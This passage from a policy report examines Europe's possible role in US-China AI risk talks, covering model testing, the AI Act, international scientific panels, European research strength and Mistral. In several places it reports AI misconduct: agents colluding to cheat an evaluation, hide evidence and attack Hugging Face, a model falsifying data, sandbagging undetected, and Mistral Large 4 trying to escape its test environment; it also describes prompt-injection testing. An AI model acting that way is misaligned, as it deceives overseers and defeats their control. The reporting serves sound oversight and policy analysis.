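AISI's headline estimate was a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best hacking model of its time. AISI regards its network results as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to bring out the Chinese models' full ability, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

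The figures also predate any Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview, which was a larger jump than usual. AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would catch up as quickly this time.

The joint test of Kimi K3 was less independent of the developer. CAISI and AISI published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to release the parameters, and they ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Until a company publishes its parameters, testers depend on whatever service it offers, and they would have the same problem with a Chinese developer that stopped publishing parameters altogether.

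Nothing prevents a European body from doing these tests. AISI estimated that a full run on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so ten runs on each would cost less than $500. The main expense is employing people who can build such a network and interpret the results.

European tests might also persuade Beijing more than American ones. CAISI presented its first DeepSeek evaluation partly as a warning about US national security (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The Just Security article, whose author formerly led AI diplomacy at the State Department, argues that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss joint assessments with allies as American protectionism. But the article also urges Washington to "degrade" China's AI developers, so Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether Europeans joining such tests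 shared that aim.

The author also recalls that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department hesitated. A European tester that published on a fixed timetable, whatever the results, would have an advantage over CAISI.

### What only legal contact could add

Testers who download GLM-5.2 can measure whether it writes working attack code, but they cannot tell what Z.ai found in its internal tests, whether Z.ai trained the model on another company's outputs, or whether the model's agents have ever escaped from a test environment. Under the Act, the AI Office can ask the provider for this information. Providers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents to the office without being asked.

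The Act also requires a company that expects to cross the computing threshold to notify the Commission before the main training run, if it plans to sell the model in the EU. The notice need only include an estimate of the computing and an explanation of how the company calculated it, but that is still more than foreign analysts usually know about a Chinese training run before it starts. The requirement would not cover a model meant only for the Chinese market or for the armed forces.

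Incident reports from open-weight developers would have a large gap, because developers cannot monitor copies that people run on their own computers. Z.ai's reports on GLM-5.2, for example, would mostly cover its online service and its laboratory. The Commission's strongest sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, is also weaker for open weights, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

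### Whether Beijing would allow it

Chinese companies may need their government's permission to answer some of the AI Office's questions. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in the country to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The rule may not cover requests from the AI Office, but the Chinese authorities would decide, and a prudent company would ask them first. They might allow a reply about copyright but block one about security.

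DeepSeek has already rejected European jurisdiction once. In January 2025, when Italy's data protection authority asked how it handled personal data, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. The AI Act has a broader scope, which makes that reply harder to defend for a model that Europeans can download, but the Commission would still have to enforce its decision against a company with few assets in the EU.

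Fines could also take a much larger share of revenue from Z.ai than from Google's parent, which could lose at most 3%. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so its maximum fine would be the fixed €15 million, roughly a sixth of that revenue. Z.ai might pay to protect its European business, or it might decide the business was too small to be worth the trouble.

### Enforcing the law and mediating

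The case for the AI Office as a go-between depends on its having answers from both American and Chinese developers. Suppose it asked ten of them whether they run agents in sealed environments, and seven said they did. It could give both governments that figure without naming any company. Neither government could easily find this out for itself, and each might believe the figure more readily than a claim by its rival. The Commission also has a reason to be accurate, because companies can challenge its decisions in court.

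Because the Commission can fine them, the companies will answer its questions narrowly, through lawyers, and probably disclose less than they would to AISI. A mediator can also keep quiet about a problem while the parties fix it, whereas the Commission might have to open proceedings. If its first big penalty fell on a Chinese company during the talks, Beijing could call it an American ally's verdict. If it fell on OpenAI, Washington would see it as the kind of foreign regulation CAISI has instructions to resist.

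Virkkunen's job adds to the doubts. She is responsible for both technological sovereignty and AI enforcement, and in the October interview she called for faster development of European models so that Europe would not depend on Chinese or American ones. That is a reasonable industrial policy, but it means her department sponsors competitors of the companies it supervises.

The EU could separate testing from enforcement, roughly as international nuclear inspectors report what they find and the UN Security Council decides on sanctions. ENISA or the Joint Research Centre could test Chinese and American models and publish the results, leaving fines to the AI Office. But the confidentiality rules would prevent the AI Office from sharing with the testers most of what it learned from the companies. The testers would be more trusted than the AI Office, but they would then know little about Chinese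 models that AISI could not already find out by downloading them.

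## Do scientific reports on AI risk give Europe authority?

Washington and Beijing have less reason to suspect an international group of scientists of taking sides than to suspect a regulator or another government's testers. Two such groups now review the evidence on AI, and Europeans belong to both. A mediator could use the groups' findings as facts that both rivals accept, but Europe might get little of the credit.

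### How the International AI Safety Report is made

At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, 30 countries agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier AI risk. Britain, the host, commissioned the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to write a report and provided a secretariat, according to the UK government. Bengio's team published the first full edition in January 2025, two interim updates later that year, and the second edition in February 2026.

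The 2026 writing team had 33 members besides Bengio. They sent early drafts to outside specialists, then sent a combined draft to a panel of government nominees, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The nominees could only give technical feedback. The writers had the final say on the text and made no policy recommendations.

In its principles for the report, the UK government (2024) asked the writers to explain where and why experts disagree. The writers were to seek consensus but could record dissenting views. The report was modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science.

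Britain still plays a large part in running the report. Nine of the 14 people in the 2026 secretariat work for AISI and the other five for Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. The Crown owns the copyright.

### Evidence and disagreement in the 2026 edition

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

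The writers did not settle the main disagreement, which was about how fast AI would progress. They considered it plausible that progress to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically, for instance if AI systems began to accelerate AI research. They were more certain that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

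A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 20-hour simulated network attack in some of its attempts. Succeeding occasionally is easier than succeeding reliably, but a negotiator who relied on the February report would have been badly prepared for what AI could do by April.

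The 2026 edition was also narrower than the first. It concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, some of which are subjects on which the EU has the most law. It sorted the remaining risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In the report, "systemic risks" meant effects on jobs and on people's autonomy, whereas the AI Act's term also covers help with weapons, so a European official and a reader of the report could mean different things by the same term.

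### Washington left and Beijing stayed

The United States took part in the first edition but declined to back the second. Bengio confirmed that the Americans had commented on drafts and then chosen not to sign the final version, and they gave no public reason. As late as July 2025, the membership list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice still included an American nominee, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

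China remained on the panel in 2026. Its nominee on the July 2025 list was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing were senior advisers, and one of the writers works for Concordia AI, which helped write the Shanghai framework. The industry reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, but no Chinese developer.

Membership of the panel is a weak form of support. The nominees did not endorse any policy, and the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that backed it. Still, a mediator who cited the 2026 edition would be citing a document that Beijing helped review and Washington no longer backed. American scientists remained involved, with 11 of the 33 writers working at American institutions.

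### Counting the Europeans

The published lists show how large a part Europeans play. In the table, the report's writers and advisers are grouped by where they work and its government nominees by whom they represent. The UN panel, the other international group, appears twice because many of its members work outside the country they are listed under.

| Group | Total | EU | Britain | EU and Britain together |
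|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report: all writers except Bengio | 33 | 5 (15%) | 11 | 16 (48%) |
| Report: lead writers and chapter leads | 5 | 3 (60%) | 1 | 4 (80%) |
| Report: senior advisers | 24 | 4 (17%) | 4 | 8 (33%) |
| Report: government and institutional nominees | 32 | 7 (22%) | 1 | 8 (25%) |
| UN panel, by country listed | 40 | 10 (25%) | 1 | 11 (28%) |
| UN panel, by workplace | 40 | 7 (18%) | 2 | 9 (23%) |

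The European share of the writers depends most on whether Britain is counted. Europeans are almost half of the team with Britain and about one in seven without it. Three writers are independent or work for an organisation that is hard to place, but even if all three were in the EU, its share would be only 24%.

People working in the EU were better represented in the senior posts. One of the two lead writers, Carina Prunkl, works at Inria, which is part of France's INESIA. Two of the three chapter leads work in the EU, one at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen and the other at SaferAI, which helps with the AI Office's tests for weapons risks. Five people are too few to show a pattern, but lead writers and chapter leads have more influence over the wording than the other writers.

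The EU's seven nominees came from six member states and the EU itself, which sent Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the AI Office. That is a lot of Europeans commenting on a draft, though they do not all represent the same government. Nobody on the writing team works for the AI Office or the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the United Nations. More than 2,600 people had applied, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

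The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists ten people under EU countries, two of them under Germany. That is a quarter of the seats, though EU states make up only 14% of the UN's members. But Anna Korhonen of Finland works at Cambridge, Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia at Princeton and Silvio Savarese of Italy at Stanford. Savarese is also chief scientist of Salesforce, and the French member and one of the Germans work for Google DeepMind and Meta. Europe has ten seats if its authority depends on its citizens, but fewer if it depends on European institutions. Two of those American companies are also among the firms whose models the panel has to assess.

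The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, describes the same conflict between acting early and waiting for evidence. It also covers subjects that Bengio's other team had dropped, such as human rights and the environment. It estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%. According to Mila, the report leaves out military uses of AI, which limits what it could contribute to a security agreement between the two countries.

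The panel wrote that most countries, "including many advanced economies", lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. It did not name the countries, but the description would fit most EU member states.

The panel can also react to events. On 21 September it published a short brief on the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the members concluded that the agents had worked together to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence, a goal nobody had given them. Making such a system more competent does not solve the problem and can make it worse, because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

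On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human direction, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Four days later the United States announced the incident channel with China. The two governments had been planning talks since May, and there is no evidence that the brief influenced them.

The panel's members do not test models, so they depend on those who do. The brief's account of about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files matches figures METR published in August, in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...". A synthesis can establish that a danger exists, but Beijing cannot learn from it whether a particular unreleased American model is dangerous, because nobody has published the evidence.

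The two groups have similar tasks but compete less than one might expect, because they share people. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and at least three other panel members have advised on the report. The UN panel has the broader mandate, since it reports to all 193 member states, while the report came out of a summit to which Britain invited 30 countries. Scholars at Fudan University welcomed the UN panel as more open and representative, especially for countries in the Global South.

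The UN panel's independence is in dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its members, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not explained how it secures its independence or demonstrates it to others.

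### What the EU publishes itself

On 16 November 2026 the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which also advises the Commission, issued a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argued that traditional safeguards are no longer enough and that applications that are risky, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing and human oversight. They also urged Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI without relying on the companies and non-European actors that develop it.

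The statement advises the EU, defends the AI Act and calls for technological sovereignty, so an American or Chinese official could read it as an argument for European policy. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel avoid this problem by making no recommendations. The panel's co-chairs said that recommendations would politicise its evidence.

The Joint Research Centre also produces studies for the Commission, but its main contribution on frontier models so far is the testing platform it is preparing with ENISA. The European Commission says the EU's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and model monitoring. No American or Chinese official has clearly cited any of these bodies on frontier risk, though the November statement is only a few weeks old.

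### Does running the assessment bring influence?

Whoever organises an assessment decides what it covers, who writes it and which terms it uses, and negotiators may adopt these choices without much thought. The IPCC is the usual example. Its first report, in 1990, helped prepare the UN climate convention of 1992, and the panel's findings have framed climate talks ever since.

There is some evidence of a similar effect on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July discussion among policy specialists. Participants said that the international report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law and that Chinese bodies use them to track risks. They also said California's incident-reporting rules draw partly on the report. If they are right, the vocabulary of an assessment run from London has entered the law of both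 China and California, the most important US state for AI. But the remarks are anonymous, and the summary does not identify the Chinese law.

The IPCC also draws authority from having governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. Neither AI group has this source of authority. The United States could leave the International AI Safety Report without contradicting anything it had approved. Copying the IPCC would be slow, however, since its assessments take six to seven years, and line-by-line approval would let Washington and Beijing remove whatever embarrassed them.

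Hosting also gives a country less authority than it might seem to. The IPCC's secretariat is in Geneva, but this gives Switzerland no special authority on climate. Britain gained visibility from its role. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that Adam Beaumont, AISI's director at the time, discussed the 2026 edition with Bengio and a Singaporean minister at the summit in India. But the role did not keep the Americans in the project or secure AISI early access to every new American model in September.

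Singapore has shown that a small state can organise a scientific document on AI safety. In July 2026 its AI Safety Institute published the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a list of research priorities for making AI safe, covering risk assessment, control and incident response. An EU member state could do the same without access to secret models. France hosted the 2025 summit where Bengio presented the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, but the report's secretariat stayed in London.

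Much of the authority belongs to the scientists themselves and moves with them. Bengio leads or co-leads both international assessments and helped write the safety chapter of the EU's Code. At least four of the nine experts behind that chapter contributed to the 2026 report as chair, adviser or reviewer. They form the kind of network Haas described, and governments trust such people partly because they do not speak for a country. A Finnish professor at Cambridge brings credit to Finland, Britain and her field, and it is hard to see how the EU could claim that credit in a negotiation.

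Europe can still use the findings even though they are not its own. When the UN's member states met in Geneva in July, senior Commission official Roberto Viola stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. A European diplomat trying to convince Beijing that agents can escape from test environments would do better to cite a panel with two Chinese members than a paper written for the Commission. In Washington, which declined to back the 2026 report, the same diplomat might get further with METR's investigation or OpenAI's account of the incident.

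## How strong is continental Europe in AI safety and evaluation research?

Scientific reports on AI risk summarise other people's research, so Europe's authority also depends on how much of that research it produces. Continental Europe, meaning the EU and Switzerland, looks respectable in published papers, with Germany alone publishing about as many on AI safety as Britain. But it looks weak in the outside testing that American companies invite for new models. None of the outside evaluators OpenAI named for GPT-6 Astra are from the EU.

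### Papers and citations

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, or ETO, publishes a count of AI safety papers by country. It covers English-language papers from 2019 to 2024 and credits a paper to a country if at least one author works for an organisation there.

| Country | Papers | Share of world total | Citations per paper | Papers in the most-cited tenth | Portion of the country's papers in that tenth |
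|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 48.1 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 35.5 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 32.3 | 264 | 10% |
| Britain | 2,471 | 4% | 37.8 | 313 | 13% |
| France | 1,159 | 2% | 32.0 | 99 at most | 9% at most |
| Italy | 1,047 | 2% | 25.5 | 100 | 10% |

Germany published 117 more papers than Britain, but Britain had 49 more among the most-cited 10%. German papers reached that group about as often as the world average, and British papers did so somewhat more often.

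The gap in the number of papers is too small to rank the two countries. ETO trained a machine learning model to identify the safety papers counted in *Still a drop in the bucket*. The model sometimes picks the wrong papers, so the results are estimates. Some papers also lack information about where their authors work, which lowers the countries' shares.

The count stops before 2025, so it describes the research base rather than the field in late 2026. Over the period, China's output grew by 365%, Germany's by 139%, Britain's by 119% and America's by 66%, so the shares have probably changed since. An earlier edition, covering 2018 to 2023, put Europe's share of the papers at 18% without specifying whether that included Britain. It put the US share at 30%, compared with 21% in the newer table, so comparing the two editions would probably suggest a false trend.

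### How the method changes the answer

ETO uses what it calls a "very broad definition" of AI safety, which includes security and related concerns. A paper on whether a car's cameras misread road signs could count alongside one on whether a model would resist being switched off. This breadth probably helps continental Europe's figures. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and industrial equipment, is the only European firm among the ten companies that published the most, with 93 papers. Few of those papers are likely to be about biological weapons or loss of control.

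The continent's research is also spread out, which the broad count does not show. The Technical University of Munich, with 340 papers, is the only European organisation among the ten most productive. Its papers average 27.5 citations each, compared with 90.3 for Carnegie Mellon's in the United States. No European organisation is among the ten with the most papers in the top 10% by citations.

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), a study of AI research as a whole, notes that researchers also disagree about how to divide credit for joint papers. Suppose researchers publish 100 safety papers in a year. American teams write 50, German teams 10 and British teams 10. Another 20 each have three authors in America and one in Germany, and the last 10 each have one author in Germany and one in Britain.

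Whole counting, which ETO uses, gives a country full credit for every paper with at least one author there, so Germany gets 40. Fractional counting splits each paper among its authors, so Germany gets 10 for the 10 papers written entirely there, 5 for the 20 papers with a quarter of their authors there, and 5 for the 10 papers with half, for a total of 20. Suppose that Germans working at American universities did 10 papers' worth of the American research. Counting by nationality instead of employer would then raise Germany's fractional total to 30.

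| Method | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Germany, whole counting by employer | 40% |
| Germany, fractional counting by employer | 20% |
| Germany, fractional counting by nationality | 30% |
| Germany and Britain, whole counting by employer | 50% |
| Germany and Britain, fractional counting by employer | 35% |

The same papers can therefore support a claim that Germany produces either a fifth or two fifths of the research. Adding whole counts across countries also counts shared papers twice. Germany has 40 papers and Britain has 20, but together they have 50, because 10 belong to both.

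ETO's figures for Germany, France and Italy add up to 4,794 papers, between 8% and 9% of the world total. That is an upper limit, since some papers are joint work. Adding Britain raises the limit to about 13%.

### People and money

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety researchers, so counting them means adding up the staff of many organisations and deciding who qualifies. A doctoral student who spends a third of her time on safety could be counted as one researcher, as a third of one, or not at all.

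Government teams are easier to compare. AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, according to Transformer, and its technical staff alone outnumber the AI Office's whole safety unit by more than two to one. The gap in research is even wider, because the unit also has to enforce the AI Act.

Money matters because serious testing uses a lot of computing. OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a standard AI chip. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that would cost $300,000. The consortium that prepares the AI Office's tests for weapons risks has about €600,000 a year for six organisations, so a single search on this scale would use about two fifths of its annual budget.

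### Who tests the American models

System cards show whose work AI companies rely on. OpenAI named five outside evaluators for Astra, and each compared the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5.

| Evaluator | Home | What it tested | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Britain | Risky behaviour, and how easily people can monitor the model | Astra solved maths problems worth about 31 minutes of human work without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol |
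| Apollo Research | Britain | Deception and sabotage | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, Sol in 36 of 100 |
| Gray Swan | United States | Resistance to hostile instructions hidden in files and web pages | Attackers with 15 tries succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for Sol |
| SecureBio | United States | Biology | Astra rebuilt published biological AI models to 83% of their original performance, Sol to 69% |
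| Irregular | Israel and the United States | Hacking | Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, Sol 34 |

Two of the five evaluators are British, and none is from elsewhere in Europe. OpenAI also hired four private firms, which it did not name, to attack the safeguards. Even if all four were in the EU and none was already in the table, the EU would have four of the nine evaluators.

Other system cards from 2026 look similar. OpenAI listed Irregular, CAISI, AISI and Apollo for GPT-5.5. Anthropic listed AISI, Apollo and Andon Labs for Claude Opus 4.6, reported tests on AISI's simulated networks for Claude Opus 5, and cited METR for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Including Astra's evaluators, that makes eight, none of them based in the EU.

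Counting by the founders' nationality also changes this result, because the EU could then claim a part in two of the eight. Apollo co-founder Marius Hobbhahn is German and did his doctorate in Tübingen, and two Swedes founded Andon Labs in San Francisco.

System cards are a poor measure of research quality, because the companies choose the evaluators and the American government influences who gets access. But they also show whose test questions the companies use. OpenAI ran four tests to judge whether Astra could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Three came wholly or partly from the American organisations SecureBio, FutureHouse and Gryphon Scientific. On SecureBio's 322 virology questions, 36 specialists averaged 22% and Astra scored 56%. A European university could have written such a test without access to an unreleased model.

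### The main continental groups

ETH Zurich has produced one of the tests that governments do use, AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an AI agent ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking and travel accounts, and hides hostile instructions in the material the agent reads. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) used it to test one of Anthropic's models. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new attack from the institute's testers succeeded 81%. Gray Swan tested Astra for the same vulnerability to hidden instructions.

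Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein in Tübingen published AutoAttack in 2020. It combines several automatic attacks on image-recognition models, so that researchers cannot make a defence look strong by choosing a weak attack. They tested it on more than 50 published models and found all but one to be less robust than their makers had claimed. AutoAttack became a standard check for new defences.

Inria has more influence in neighbouring fields such as privacy. In 2013 researchers there helped develop geo-indistinguishability, a way of adding random noise to a phone's location so that an app can find nearby restaurants without receiving the user's exact location. Such work falls under the broad heading of "trustworthy AI" but is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

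The non-profits work more directly on the gravest risks. SaferAI in Paris rates how the largest AI companies manage risk, and journalists and campaigners cite its ratings. CeSIA, also in Paris, publishes the *AI Safety Atlas*, an online textbook for newcomers to the field. Some institutions also collaborate across the EU's border. In 2024, ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI published COMPL-AI, which translates the AI Act's general principles into tests for language models. Whole counting would give both Switzerland and Bulgaria full credit for it.

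The best-known university results are about defending models against attackers, and the best-known non-profit work is about company policy and teaching. None of this work measures whether a model can help make a weapon or escape human control, the dangers the United States and China would be most likely to negotiate about.

### Where the researchers go

Europe loses many AI experts to the United States, as the AI Office has found in its hiring. Speaking to Transformer, Siddhi Pal of Interface named London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam and Barcelona as European alternatives to Brussels. Three of these are in the EU, so some researchers who avoid Brussels are still available to European universities and companies. Pal was speaking of AI experts in general, and safety specialists may be more willing to move because so many of their jobs are in London and the San Francisco area.

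People also move to continental Europe. Florian Tramèr, whose group at ETH Zurich built AgentDojo, did his doctorate at Stanford and worked at Google before joining ETH. The AI Office has both recruited staff from AISI and lost staff to it.

European researchers who have moved abroad would be easier to recruit than their absence suggests. Commission staff must be EU citizens, so a German at AISI can apply for a post at the AI Office but a British colleague cannot. The EU could therefore recruit trained people from London and California, although it would have to persuade them to give up better pay and more interesting access to models.

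### A strong base or a thin field?

Optimists can argue that continental Europe has the scientists and lacks only access and money. Germany publishes as many papers as Britain, and ETH Zurich and Tübingen have produced tests that others rely on. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes that Europe has only 5% of the world's AI computing power and recommends that European governments hire AI experts at close to industry pay and invest in basic safety science.

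Britain's experience somewhat supports this view. Britain published no more safety papers than Germany, yet within two years of founding AISI it had a large group of government testers. In July 2026, Nature's *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* reported that Britain was gaining influence through its growing AI safety community.

Pessimists would answer that Britain had more talent to draw on than its papers suggest. AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, and Jade Leung from OpenAI. Brussels has no company like DeepMind nearby. On this view, the continent's own field is thin, and its best people already work in London and San Francisco.

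European institutes could have tested China's open-weight models cheaply and without permission, yet governments and the press still relied on tests from AISI and CAISI. Europe lacked people with experience of such work, which supports the pessimists on tests of dangerous abilities.

The optimists have the better case on security research. If the United States and China wanted a common test of whether outsiders can hijack their AI agents, ETH Zurich would be an obvious place to ask, and Swiss neutrality might make the test easier for China to accept. The EU could pay for some of the work, but Switzerland would get most of the credit.

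## Does having Mistral strengthen Europe's position in talks on AI risk?

Continental Europe's universities study AI models, but few of its companies build large ones. The main exception is Mistral AI, a three-year-old company in Paris. It previewed its biggest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the parameters on 29 October, as Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported. A company that trains such models knows things that outside testers can only infer, so Mistral could in principle strengthen Europe's position in talks on AI risk.

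### How far Mistral is behind the leaders

According to Mistral (2026), Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters but saves computing by using only about 52 billion of them for each word, a design called a mixture of experts. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, a small cluster for a model of this size. Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4* treated this as an achievement.

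Mistral raised €3 billion in its latest funding round, according to CNA's *France's Mistral announces new AI model*. Its backers include ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and Samsung. The company had released no new model since May, and in August it began offering its customers GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, gave the preview of Mistral Large 4 a score of 38 on version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index. That was the highest score for a model from outside the United States and China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, but at least five Chinese open-weight models scored higher.

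| Model | Developer | Country | Index score (v4.3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | United States | 53 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 44 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | Mistral | France | 38 |

Mistral trained the model for another three weeks before releasing the parameters, and announced "massive improvements" in coding and cyber defence. The overall gain was small, with Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* giving the released model 26 points and the preview 25. The same preview had earlier scored 38, so Artificial Analysis must have made its index harder in the meantime, and the earlier and current scores can't be compared.

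Mistral makes its boldest claims about computer security. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it, Large 4 scored 82%, more than any other model. But GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to zero because they refused the task, as Mistral pointed out. Artificial Analysis combines CyberGym with two other tests in its Cyber Index, and the published index scores match a simple average of the three.

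| Model | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym | Cyber Index | Average without CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 | 50 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 63% | 26% | 79% | 56 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 | 43 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 56% | 20% | 74% | 50 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 | 34 |

Large 4 ranks last of the five models when the test that the American models refused is excluded. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) concluded that the independent results bore out Mistral's claims about cybersecurity. That is fair for a company needing a model that will work on its own software, but the results are much weaker evidence that Mistral's engineers have dealt with hacking abilities as strong as those of the American models.

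### What Mistral has published about safety

At the Seoul summit in 2024, Mistral and 15 other companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In December 2025 METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed Mistral among the companies that had not done so.

Mistral has since had a second reason to write a safety framework, because it signed the Code and Large 4 probably counts as a model with systemic risk under the AI Act. If each of the 3,800 chips managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a realistic assumption, the cluster would pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. Mistral would then have to give the AI Office a full framework but might not have to publish even a summary, so the Office could know how Mistral manages risk without the US and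 Chinese governments knowing.

The company has been just as reserved about its training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave it zero for explaining how it acquires data and quoted its help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." The AI Act now requires a public summary of the training data for any new general-purpose model, so Mistral can't fully keep to this policy for Large 4.

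Mistral's published safety results are mostly about how often its models refuse harmful requests. In Mistral's own tests on three public sets of prompts, Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests, compared with 94% for Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Refusal rates matter less for an open-weight model, because users can remove the safeguards.

In May 2025 the security company Enkrypt AI reported that two of Mistral's models were 60 times more prone than OpenAI's to produce child sexual exploitation content, according to Newswav's *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation*. The testers had hidden instructions inside image files. Enkrypt sells protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in a striking result. The models are also now old.

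### Does a firm behind the frontier know frontier risks?

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had tried to go beyond its testing environment and that software had contained the attempts. He was describing the kind of behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face, in a model that scores well below OpenAI's. European officials who want to understand how such attempts begin could therefore ask Mistral's engineers in Paris.

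But some of the most worrying findings of 2026, such as Astra's ability to underperform undetected when told to, came only from models stronger than Mistral's. Mistral may not see such problems until its own models reach that level. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of the delay, although the estimate covers only hacking and Mistral's models are behind several of the Chinese ones.

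A firm in Mistral's position also knows how a powerful model behaves once other people run it on their own computers, a question OpenAI and Anthropic have less reason to study. Any US-China agreement would have to address this, since so many Chinese models are open-weight.

### What could a home developer add to diplomacy?

Mistral's engineers could help draft an agreement on AI risk. Large 4 went from 28% to 41% on Terminal-Bench, a test of working through a computer's command line, in the three weeks between its preview and its release. If an agreement allowed a company to test a model once and then keep training it, a gain of that size could go undetected. Engineers who have run such training can tell negotiators how much extra training should trigger a new test and which records a company would need to keep, which officials who have only tested finished models would find harder to judge.

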